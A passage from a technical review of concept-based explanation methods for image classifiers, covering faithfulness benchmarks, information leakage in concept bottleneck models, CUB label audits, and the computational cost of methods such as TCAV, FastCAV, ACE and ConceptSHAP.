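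To test whether such measures can be trusted, Kumar and Ahuja applied three of them to explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The network was a ResNet-50 adapted to Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 classes. For a perfect explanation, they gave each class a single concept, using the direction of the class's weight vector in the final layer as the concept and the vector's length as its importance. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and then the directions as well. The table shows the share of the model's top predictions that each measure recovered, followed by the probability error.

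| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's measure | ICE's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 |
| Random importances | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
| Random directions and importances | 97.6%, 0.125 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's measure scored random concepts far better than the perfect explanation. ICE's measure detected random directions but not random importances, because it rebuilds the activations without using the importances. Only the SURF score got worse at each step. Its perfect value in the top row was guaranteed, since the perfect explanation consists of the weights that the surrogate multiplies, but the other two rows are a fair test.

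In the perfect setting, the concept scores already determine every logit, so the small network trained to rebuild activations for ConceptSHAP could have recovered all the predictions. The 9% must therefore reflect a failure of training rather than missing information. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the network to match logits instead, it recovered about 6% in all three settings. The check therefore doesn't establish that ConceptSHAP generally scores random concepts higher. But a measure that depends so much on training a separate network is a poor guide to the quality of an explanation.

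### Seven methods with five concepts per class

Kumar and Ahuja also used SURF to compare seven methods that discover concepts, again on the ResNet-50. Each method could use five concepts per class, which for the sparse autoencoder meant 505 concepts shared among the 101 classes, with five active at a time. CDISCO, the only method not described above, finds directions with a technique related to PCA and uses gradients to score them.

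| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Top predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

An explanation can keep the model's top prediction and still be inaccurate. ICE kept the top prediction for nearly every image, but its probabilities were far from the model's. If the model gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9 and the explanation gives it 0.3, with the rest spread over other classes, the top class is the same but the error is about 0.6.

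Random explanations had an error of 0.883 on this network, so CRAFT and ConceptSHAP did no better than chance by this measure. For CRAFT, the problem is probably scale. Its Sobol indices lie between 0 and 1, and multiplying by them may produce logits so small that all classes get similar probabilities, even though the right class usually still has the highest. Sobol indices and ConceptSHAP's shares of accuracy were not designed as multipliers. A bad SURF score means that readers can't calculate the model's output from the published numbers. That is a shortcoming, but the numbers may still rank the concepts usefully.

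ConceptSHAP was at a further disadvantage. It is designed to find a set of concepts that is complete as a whole, but Kumar and Ahuja had it find 100 shared concepts and then kept only the five most important for each class. They also used a third-party version of the code, which they had to modify.

They give two main reasons for the errors. The first is that most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, but SURF also applies the zebra concepts to images of fire engines, because every logit affects the probabilities. The concepts describe such images badly. MCD and HU-MCD do better because their subspaces capture more of the activation than single directions do. The second reason is that most methods search for concepts without including reproduction of the logits as a goal.

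The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest probability error on two other networks, an Inception-V3 (0.226) and a VGG11 (0.567), but on the VGG11 it kept only 62% of the top predictions, compared with 94% for ICE. On a network that detects 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities, MCD matched 97% of the attribute predictions, compared with 82% for the autoencoder. So the autoencoder is the best of the seven overall, but not on every task.

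As the number of concepts grew, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved slightly or got worse. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts, which qualifies the claim, based on a deletion test, that HU-MCD is more faithful.

The benchmark covers only the final layer, where the step from activations to logits is linear. It includes no score for ACE and doesn't measure whether people can understand the concepts. It also leaves out bottleneck models because they replace the original classifier. In a plain PCBM, the weights times the concept scores equal the new model's logits apart from a constant, so the SURF error would be zero even if the concepts were random.

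### Contributions that add up in earlier layers

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) extends exact contributions to earlier layers by changing the network. It uses B-cos layers, whose output for any given image equals their input multiplied by a matrix. Although the matrix depends on the image, multiplying the matrices of successive layers still splits the logit exactly. A sparse autoencoder in the middle of the network supplies the concepts, and the later layers receive only its reconstruction. This lowers accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%.

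For a photograph of a school bus, an early concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit. In another example, the network labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", and concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both classes. Because the classes share concepts, a user can see what they have in common. Methods that find separate concepts for each class can't show this.

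Parchami-Araghi and colleagues still used a deletion test to compare their concept contributions with other importance scores. Deleting concepts in order of contribution lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than deleting them in order of Sobol index or gradient, especially in early layers. In one early layer, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a small group of concepts contributed to every prediction. Ranking by contribution still worked better when they exempted that group from deletion.

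Contributions that add up exactly to the logit also don't show how the logit would change without a concept, because the matrix changes with the input. Suppose the weight on both stripes and grass equals the sum of their scores. If image A scores 3 for stripes and 1 for grass, the weight is 4, so stripes contribute 12 and grass contributes 4 to a logit of 16. Without stripes, the weight and the logit both fall to 1, so the logit drops by 15 rather than 12.

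## What a bottleneck costs in accuracy, and where its accuracy comes from

Net2Vec, TCAV, ACE and ConceptSHAP do not reduce the classifier's accuracy because they leave it unchanged. ConceptSHAP trains a small network, but only to measure completeness, and the original classifier still makes every prediction. A bottleneck makes the predictions itself, so it loses accuracy when its concepts omit something useful, unless its concept scores also carry information beyond the named concepts.

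### Comparing models on the same encoder

Published accuracies for the same bottleneck vary widely. On CUB, PCBM's accuracy ranges from 58.8% in its original paper to 82.5% in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026). The 2026 paper also reports 76.1% for label-free CBM on CUB, compared with 58.6% in a table that Cagliyan and colleagues compiled. On ImageNet, label-free CBM's accuracy is 67.5% in that table and 72.0% in the method's original paper.

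Much of this variation probably comes from the encoder, the network that turns an image into activations, and some from the list of concepts. The original PCBM has low accuracy on CUB mainly because the classifier it converted was only 61.2% accurate. The bottleneck lowered this by 2.4 points.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* compares four encoders on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each bottleneck learned its concept scores from one of four vision-language models. The table gives the best and worst of the four results for each encoder, next to the result of an ordinary linear classifier on the same activations.

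| Encoder | Linear classifier | Best bottleneck | Worst bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 90.1% | 85.6% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 89.3% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 96.1% | 93.6% |

The least accurate bottleneck on the Perception Encoder is more accurate than the ResNet-50 classifier with no bottleneck. The accuracy lost by adding a bottleneck is therefore the difference from a linear classifier on the same encoder, not from a figure in another paper.

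The accuracy lost by using a bottleneck depends heavily on the task. The next table gives results from *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* for four datasets. Food101 contains photographs of dishes, and FunnyBirds contains computer-generated birds.

| Dataset | Linear classifier | PCBM with example images | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 | 93.1% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| CUB | 84.4% | 82.5% | 76.1% |
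| CelebA | 39.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% |
| FunnyBirds | 78.8% | 58.9% | 19.8% |

The label-free CBM loses 1.4 points on Food101 and 59 on FunnyBirds, presumably because a language model can't describe invented species.

Some recent bottlenecks lose almost no accuracy. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) reports an average loss of 0.41 points across its datasets, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) reports 77–80% on ImageNet with three encoders. The loss may be small because the concepts describe everything the task needs, or because the concept scores carry information that isn't in the concepts' names.

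### One concept that predicts almost as well as ten

Leakage is class information in the concept scores beyond what the named concepts express. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines it with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*Ĉᵢ*; *Y*) > *I*(*Cᵢ*; *Y*)

Here *Cᵢ* is the true label of concept *i*, *Ĉᵢ* is the model's representation of it, and *Y* is the class. A concept's score can also leak information about another concept, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* proposes a separate measure for each kind of leakage.

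In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues demonstrated leakage with the knee x-rays. They trained single-concept bottlenecks and compared them with a model that received the concept's true value. A bottleneck that passes on only the concept shouldn't beat that model.

Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of the tenth concept alone gave an error of 0.80 grades. With only that concept, the independent bottleneck had an error of 0.79, the sequential one 0.75 and the jointly trained one 0.44. The joint model did almost as well as it did with all ten concepts, where its error was 0.42. Its single score must have contained a good deal of information about the grade that the concept's label didn't.

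Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended. They treat the sequential models as roughly equal to the true concept values, but the sequential error was lower for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, and equal for the other. The sequential models also leaked, though much less.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed how this can happen even when the encoder never sees the class during training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct answer to both was always no. A second network then used the two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. With the true concept labels it could only have guessed, with 50% accuracy, but with the scores it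 was right 69% of the time.

The extra information is in the size of the scores. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it might score 0.1 for "4" where the 0 scores 0.001. Both scores mean "not a 4", but the difference helps to separate odd digits from even ones.

In another test, the class depended on whether at least two of three unrelated concepts were present, and a joint bottleneck had labels for only two of them. The true values of those two decide the class only when they agree, which happens half the time. Predicting the class from those values alone gives an AUC (the probability that a positive example gets a higher score than a negative one) of 0.875. The bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have contained information about the third concept. Adding an unlabelled score for the missing concept didn't reliably keep that information out of the other two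 scores.

Rounding every score to yes or no removes the differences in size. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can still reveal a lot about an image, because the pattern of answers identifies it. Sinha and Zhang report in their survey that yes-or-no scores leak more than graded ones, the opposite of the original finding. Because of this leakage, readers can't conclude from a large weight on "increased tremors" in a Parkinson's model that tremors and Parkinson's go together in the data.

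### Bottlenecks filled with random concepts

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how much a linear bottleneck can pass on without any meaningful concepts. Suppose an ordinary linear classifier computes a logit from *d* activations with weights *w*. A second classifier sees only *k* random mixtures of those activations and tries to reproduce the logit. Its average squared error *E*(*k*) satisfies

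*E*(*k*) ≤ λ · (1 − *k*/*d*) · |*w*|² if *k* < *d*, and *E*(*k*) = 0 if *k* ≥ *d*

where λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. With 512 activations, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 reproduce the logit exactly. The label-free CBM for ImageNet has about 4,500 concepts on top of 2,048 activations, so only the limit on its non-zero weights stops it from passing everything through.

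*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* tested the same weakness with concept lists unrelated to the images. Linear bottlenecks reached over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 with terms from Roman law, and also with random strings such as "yeoxs". The paper proposes adding a non-linear step to the part that computes concept scores, so that the two layers no longer reduce to one multiplication. With this step, accuracy with random strings fell by about 25 points to near 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so the step only partly fixes the problem.

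Srivastava and colleagues instead limit how many concepts each class can use. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class, and they recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5. For their model, VLG-CBM, a language model lists features for each class, and an object detector then labels the training images by looking for the features listed for each image's class. The table gives accuracy at five concepts per class.

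| Dataset and encoder | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In three of the four rows, random concepts do clearly worse than real ones, as intended. In the last row, random concepts beat the label-free CBM by 15 points. This ResNet-18 had already learned to classify the CUB species, so its activations probably separate them well enough that five random mixtures are sufficient. Accuracy under a limit of five is therefore not a reliable sign of meaningful concepts, and a random baseline on the same encoder is still necessary.

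VLG-CBM's labels may also leak the image's class. The detector searches each image only for features on the list for its class. If "striped tail" is on one species' list but not on another's, the label will be "absent" for every photograph of the other species, even those with a visible striped tail. A network trained on such labels can predict them more accurately by recognising the species first.

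The limit more clearly benefits readers. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class in an unrestricted label-free CBM, 49% of its predictions on CUB changed. A list of its top five concepts can therefore leave out concepts that decided the prediction.

### What the CUB labels can support

CUB is the standard test for bottlenecks, and Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined it in detail in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, starting with the labels. Most studies follow Koh and colleagues and give every photograph of a species the same 112 concept labels. The original crowd workers described each photograph separately, and their labels match the species-level ones for only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the answers the workers were certain of raises this to 84%.

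The mismatch has several causes. A bird's legs may be hidden behind a branch, but the class-level label still lists their colour. Males and females of one species can look different, and the majority vote drops the less common plumage. The workers also made mistakes, such as describing a bird's tail when only its head was in the picture.

High concept accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily show that a network sees the concepts in each photograph. A network that reported exactly what the workers saw would score about 82% against the class-level labels, while the CBMs and CEMs in the audit scored about 95%. Some of the difference may come from the workers' errors, but a network can also get every class-level label right by recognising the species and recalling that species' labels, which is the only way it can get them right for parts that aren't visible.

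Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well the concepts alone identify a species. They trained several kinds of classifier on the workers' actual per-image labels, without the photographs. The best, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time, while common CBMs and CEMs exceed 70%. Concepts could support more than 37.5% accuracy, because the labels contain errors and a photograph shows degrees of redness that a yes-or-no label can't record. But 37.5% is so far below 70% that CBMs and CEMs probably don't get all their extra accuracy from the named concepts.

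### Where the extra accuracy enters

Part of a bottleneck's accuracy can come from information that bypasses the concept scores. A CEM passes a vector for each concept to its class model but displays only a probability. With class-level concept labels, the CEM in the audit was 76.9% accurate. A linear classifier given only the displayed probabilities reached 69.7%, and one given the vectors reached 75.0%. With per-image labels, the accuracy gap between the CEM and the classifier given only the probabilities grew from 7 points to 15.

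The ordinary CBM had a gap of 3.6 points with class-level labels. Its class model receives only the concept scores, so this gap probably comes from the limits of the fitted classifier. A few points of the CEM's gap may have the same cause.

Leakage inside the scores is harder to trace. To trace it, Saralajew and colleagues trained networks that differed in how much of the picture each feature could depend on. They used BagNets, which compute each feature from a small square patch, and trained them on class-level concept labels without species labels. They then froze the concept scores and fitted a linear classifier to predict species from them.

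| Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The images were 224 by 224 pixels, so a 33 by 33 patch covered about 2% of each one. Restricting features to such patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. Much of the species information in the ResNet-50's scores therefore depended on evidence spread over an area larger than a patch.

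Some of that evidence is legitimate, because the 112 concepts include a bird's size and overall shape, which nobody can judge from a small patch. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that a BagNet also differs from a ResNet-50 in other ways. They point out that 42.8% is close to the 37.5% that the true concept labels support. But the comparison is loose, because the 37.5% comes from per-image labels, and the same local network trained on per-image labels reached only 25.2%.

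Adding the species to the training objective raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected this trade-off in joint training, and here it appears even in a network limited to small image patches.

The length of the activation vector is another route. An ordinary concept score is

*s* = |*w*| · |*a*| · cos θ

where *w* holds the concept's weights, *a* holds the activations and θ is the angle between them. The angle describes how well the image matches the concept. The length |*a*| is the same for all concepts, so a long vector makes many scores extreme at once. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy hardly changed, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy collapsed from 39.8% to 3.4%. They conclude that the length carries class information. Squeezing all scores into the range from −1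 to 1 may also have made the species model harder to train.

### Wing colour from the head

Small patches let us check where in an image a concept score comes from. Saralajew and colleagues found the highest-scoring patch for each concept and measured whether it was within about 34 pixels of the body part in the concept's name. The table shows how often it was, for networks trained on each kind of label.

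| Body part | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the network mostly used the head, even for concepts about the wings or the tail. This is because the head is the most distinctive part of many species, and every photograph of a species has the same labels, so a patch that identifies the species predicts all of them. Margeloiu and colleagues had already found that heatmaps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, but they suspected that the heatmap methods might be at fault. Here the network's structure guarantees that the score came from that patch.

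Per-image labels reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Tails and legs are small, which may be why the network still rarely found them.

A CEM has no such patches, so Saralajew and colleagues blurred the named body part and measured the change in the concept's score. The score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.031 when they blurred an unrelated part. Blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the prediction depended on the part even though the score that should describe it hardly did. In the local network, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1.

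The contrast somewhat exaggerates the difference between the models. Probabilities near 1 barely move when the logit changes. For example, when the logit falls from 5 to 4, the probability only falls from 0.993 to 0.982. But this can't explain why the named part and an unrelated part had nearly the same effect.

These results also make manual corrections doubtful. If a score for "red wing" mostly reflects the head, a birdwatcher who changes the score after looking at the wing is mostly changing information about the head. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test such corrections, and CUB's labels are unusually poor, so the size of the problem on other datasets is unknown.

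### Whether a useful bottleneck needs leakage

To remove the leakage, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a training penalty that pushes each representation to keep only what is relevant to its own concept.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues against trying to eliminate leakage. It reasons that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate and few people will use it. The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The representation must contain the information about the class that is in the image but missing from the concept labels. It must also keep the information about each concept separate, so that correcting a concept doesn't destroy the other information. To encourage this, training also minimizes the class loss computed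 with every concept set to its true value.

The main experiment used only 22 of CUB's concepts. A hybrid bottleneck with 500 additional unlabelled numbers was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM. Its concept scores were about equally good, and it also responded well to corrections. For each species, the two models had an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights in common, nearly the same as two independent CBMs trained from different random starts (4.5). When the hybrid was trained without the extra loss, the average was 2.0.

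This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to ruin a model's use of its named concepts. But the hybrid's 26-point lead comes from numbers that nobody can interpret, and 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The paper argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't explain what its concepts omit either. That is true, but such a model doesn't use the omitted information, so its explanation covers everything that went into the prediction.

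The paper also treats the full list of 112 CUB concepts as complete, because each species has its own set of labels. By the audit's measure, the full list supports only 37.5% accuracy on real photographs, which strengthens the argument that some leakage is unavoidable. Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be benign, but want its source identified before the accuracy is credited to the concepts. Meeting the two conditions doesn't identify the source, because neither requires a score to depend on the named body part, and a model could meet both while inferring wing colour from the head.

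### Learning from an ordinary classifier

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* tries to recover accuracy through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. The teacher is an ordinary linear classifier on the same encoder. After the bottleneck learns its concept scores, its final classifier learns from both the true classes and the teacher's logits.

The teacher's outputs contain more information than the labels. For a zebra photograph, the label is just "zebra", but the teacher might give logits of 4 for zebra, 2 for horse and 0 for cow, or probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Distillation divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the resemblance to a horse counts for more in training.

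| Dataset | Bottleneck | With distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.3% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Places365 | 33.6% | 35.4% | 47.3% |

Distillation closed about a third of the accuracy gap on ImageNet100 and an eighth on Places365. Unlike the residual in a PCBM-h, it adds no second route from the image to the class. The concept scores are fixed before the teacher is used, so distillation can't add class information to them, but it can train the final classifier to make better use of any that has already leaked in. The paper cautions that distilled models still need testing for leakage, and the result with random strings, which came from the same distilled design, suggests that they would fail a strict test.

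## What each method costs to compute

Building an explanation requires computation once, and each further image or question requires a smaller amount. Human labelling is a separate expense. Most computing time goes into fitting weights and passing images through the network. A forward pass computes activations and logits. A backward pass computes gradients and takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass.

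### Computing a CAV by averaging

TCAV needs a new CAV for every concept, layer and random set, and each CAV normally requires training a linear classifier. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues replace the training with two averages:

μ = average of *a*(*x*) over the concept images and the random images together

*v* = average of (*a*(*x*) − μ) over the concept images alone

Here *a*(*x*) is the list of activations for image *x*. The method scales *v* to length 1 and places the boundary through μ. Suppose two concept images have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two random images have (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The concept average is (4, 2) and the overall average μ is (2, 1), so *v* points along (2, 1). An image counts as showing the concept if twice its first activation plus its second exceeds 5.

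FastCAV gives the same direction as Fisher's discriminant, an older linear classifier, when the two sets of images are the same size and the activations in each follow a normal distribution that varies equally in all directions. The usual TCAV classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), gives the direction that Fisher's discriminant would find from the support vectors alone, which are the examples that determine the boundary. In large layers, most examples are support vectors. In a late layer of a ResNet-50, they made up 77% of the concept images and 98% of the random ones.

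Real activations don't meet these conditions exactly. In seven networks, the two kinds of CAV had an average cosine similarity across layers of 0.81 to 0.90. Their accuracy was usually similar, but it differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the CAVs. FastCAV was more accurate in nearly two thirds of those cases. In one layer of a vision transformer, however, the SVM was 95% accurate and FastCAV only 55%.

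### How much time averaging saves

For *n* images and *d* activations, the number of operations grows as follows:

- An exactly solved SVM needs on the order of max(*n*, *d*) · min(*n*, *d*)² operations.
- An SVM trained in *T* approximate passes over the images needs *T* · *n* · *d*.
- FastCAV needs *n* · *d*.

The tested layers of Inception-v3 have 206,169 activations on average. For a layer of that size and 120 images, FastCAV needs about 25 million operations, while the exact SVM needs about 3 billion, or 120 times as many. Schmalwasser and colleagues used the approximate SVM because it was the fastest of the three versions they tested.

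The table gives the measured time to compute one CAV on ordinary processors, averaged over layers. Stability is the average cosine similarity between CAVs computed for the same concept with 30 different random sets.

| Network | SVM time | FastCAV time | SVM stability | FastCAV stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 44.7 s | 0.4 s | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 135.4 s | 1.1 s | 0.40 | 0.82 |
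| ViT-B/16 | 50.5 s | 1.1 s | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 301.6 s | 6.1 s | 0.22 | 0.68 |

For RegNetY, a network averaging 1.9 million activations per tested layer, the SVM computation exceeded the four-day limit, while FastCAV took 8.2 seconds per CAV.

FastCAV is more stable than the SVM because the concept images stay the same and only the overall average changes between random sets. The SVM is also trained from scratch each time with a randomized solver, so not all of its instability comes from the random images. In a smaller rerun on Inception-v3, logistic regression, another linear classifier, had a stability of 0.60, compared with 0.39 for the SVM and 0.83 for FastCAV, though a stable CAV can still represent the wrong thing.

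When Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated some of the original TCAV experiments on GoogLeNet, both kinds of CAV led to similar conclusions, and the scores usually varied less with FastCAV.

### One hundred concepts on Inception-v3

Testing 100 concepts in one layer, with 30 random sets for each, requires 3,000 CAVs. The SVM takes about 37 hours to compute them, at 44.7 seconds each, while FastCAV takes 20 minutes, at 0.4 seconds each.

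The absolute times are doubtful, however. In the smaller rerun, the same paper reports 1.37 seconds per CAV for the SVM on Inception-v3 and 0.013 seconds for FastCAV. At those speeds, the 3,000 CAVs would take 68 minutes with the SVM and 39 seconds with FastCAV. The smaller figures seem more plausible, because a processor core that does a billion additions a second needs about 0.025 seconds for 25 million.

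The larger figures may be totals for several CAVs, although Schmalwasser and colleagues describe them as averages for one. On Inception-v3, the larger figures are about 30 times the smaller ones, which matches the 30 random sets per concept. But the factor is different for other networks, so this explanation is only a guess. FastCAV is over 100 times faster on Inception-v3 in both sets of figures, so this speedup is much more certain than the 37 hours.

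FastCAV's speed matters most for large jobs. For a chest x-ray network, an SVM took only 0.44 seconds per CAV, so 3,000 CAVs would take 22 minutes. But Schmalwasser and colleagues also followed texture concepts through the 90 epochs (passes over the training images) of a ResNet-50's training, in four layers and with 100 random sets. That makes 36,000 CAVs per concept. At the rerun's speeds for the ResNet-50, one concept would take 29 hours with the SVM and 10 minutes with FastCAV.

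After computing the CAVs, TCAV calculates one gradient for each photograph of the class. It uses the same gradient for every concept in a layer, so testing 3,000 CAVs on 50 zebra photographs takes 50 backward passes and 150,000 dot products. TCAV can reuse the CAVs to test a new class and the gradients to test a new concept.

Net2Vec also reuses its forward passes. Once the network has processed the probe images, fitting one yes-or-no concept in AlexNet's fifth layer adjusts only 256 weights and a constant. Locating a concept takes more computation, because each fitting step uses 256 filters at 169 positions, or 43,264 values per image.

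### Why ACE's cost grows with the number of classes

ACE passes every segment through the network separately. With the settings Ghorbani and colleagues used, 50 photographs per class and 145 segments per photograph, this takes up to 7,250 forward passes per class. Each round of K-means then compares up to 7,250 points with 25 centres. These comparisons, up to 181,250 per round, take little computation relative to the forward passes.

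Computing the TCAV scores can take longer than discovering the concepts. If ACE keeps all 25 clusters and pairs each with 30 random sets, it needs 750 CAVs. At the rerun's speeds, computing them takes 17 minutes with the SVM and 10 seconds with FastCAV.

Explaining one class therefore takes little compute, but ACE can't reuse its clusters for the next class. Explaining all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 7.25 million forward passes, nearly six times as many as one epoch of training on ImageNet. Training the network for 90 epochs still takes far more, about 115 million forward passes and as many backward passes.

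### How ConceptSHAP avoids trying every subset

Yeh and colleagues report that ConceptSHAP converges much faster than training a classifier from scratch, because it trains only the concept directions and the small network *g*. The importance scores are harder to compute because they depend on every subset of the concepts. Ten concepts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and the 53 concepts of the animal experiment have about 9 quadrillion.

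KernelSHAP, the method that Yeh and colleagues use instead, measures completeness for a sample of subsets and fits a linear formula to the results:

*C*(*S*) ≈ sum of *sᵢ* over the concepts in *S*

The fit gives most weight to very small and very large subsets, because these show most clearly what a single concept adds. It also requires the scores of all the concepts to add up to the completeness of the full set. In the earlier example, stripes alone had a completeness of 0.6, grass alone 0.3, and both together 0.8. The two scores must add up to 0.8 while staying as close as possible to 0.6 and 0.3, so the fit lowers each by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.25. These are the exact Shapley values. With many concepts, the sample omits most subsets, so the scores are estimates.

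The definition of completeness calls for the best possible *g* for each subset. Training a new *g* for each one would take a lot of computation, even for a few thousand subsets. Reusing one *g* follows the definition less strictly but needs only a test run per subset. With ten concepts and the 2,965 evaluation images of the animal experiment, testing all 1,024 subsets this way would take about 3 million passes through *g* and the network's later layers.

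### Training an encoder or reusing one

Training a CBM requires a forward and a backward pass for every training image in every epoch. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports 1.13 minutes per epoch on one GPU (a processor suited to neural networks) for a CBM with 21.4 million trainable parameters. At that speed, 100 epochs would take just under two hours. A concept embedding model took 1.40 minutes per epoch.

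Training a PCBM involves running each training image through a frozen network once, saving the activations, and fitting the concept directions and a linear classifier. CUB has about 5,900 training photographs, so this takes about 5,900 forward passes. Training a CBM for 100 epochs takes about 590,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, that is about 300 times as much computation as the PCBM needs.

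Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a single GPU and limited the linear fit to 5,000 steps. The closest available timing is from *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which tests a PCBM with an added graph of relations between concepts. This version took under 3 minutes on a set of flower photographs. The graph version of an ordinary CBM averaged 8 to 12 minutes on CUB and a set of chest x-rays. The datasets differ, so these times are only a rough guide to how much faster a PCBM is.

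Label-free CBM took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one GPU, depending on the dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues spent most of that time saving the activations of two networks, the original classifier and CLIP, for every training image. With the activations saved, training took less than 4 hours on every dataset, including ImageNet. Someone who wants to try a different concept list can therefore skip the longest step. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) reports about 4 hours to train a CBM on saved concept scores for ImageNet.

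That figure doesn't include the step that computes each new image's concept scores by solving an optimisation problem. Most bottlenecks don't need this step and produce both the prediction and its explanation in one forward pass per new image.

Correcting concepts by hand usually takes almost no computing time. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), correcting ten concepts in each of 512 images took 0.8 to 1.7 milliseconds in a CBM with yes-or-no concepts. A model that also adjusts related concepts after each correction took 0.7 to 1.2 seconds, or about 2 milliseconds per image.

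Checking the concepts can take longer than building the bottleneck. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measured how long it took to evaluate five models on 2,405 test images. One measure of concept quality took 35 to 52 minutes per model, and another took between 8 minutes and almost 8 hours.

### The costs side by side

"Measured" marks a reported running time, and "derived" marks a count calculated from the method's steps and settings. The times come from different machines and datasets, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

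| Method | Building the explanation | Each further image or question |
|---|---|---|
| Net2Vec | One forward pass per probe image, then 256 weights per concept in AlexNet's fifth layer (derived) | One forward pass and a weighted sum per image (derived) |
| TCAV with an SVM | 1.4 or 44.7 s per CAV on Inception-v3 (measured) | One gradient per image of a new class, or 30 CAVs for a new concept (derived) |
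| TCAV with FastCAV | 0.013 or 0.4 s per CAV on Inception-v3 (measured) | The same number of gradients or CAVs (derived) |
| ACE | Up to 7,250 forward passes per class, plus up to 750 CAVs (derived) | The full cost again for a new class (derived) |
| ConceptSHAP | Training of the directions and *g*, then one test per sampled subset (derived) | The subset tests again on a new class's images, without new training (derived) |
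| CBM | 1.1 minutes per epoch (measured) | One forward pass per image (derived), under 2 ms to correct 512 images (measured) |
| PCBM | One forward pass per training image and a linear fit (derived), under 3 minutes for a graph version (measured) | One forward pass per image (derived) |
| Label-free CBM | A few minutes to 20 hours (measured) | One forward pass per image (derived) |

### The review's ratings against these figures

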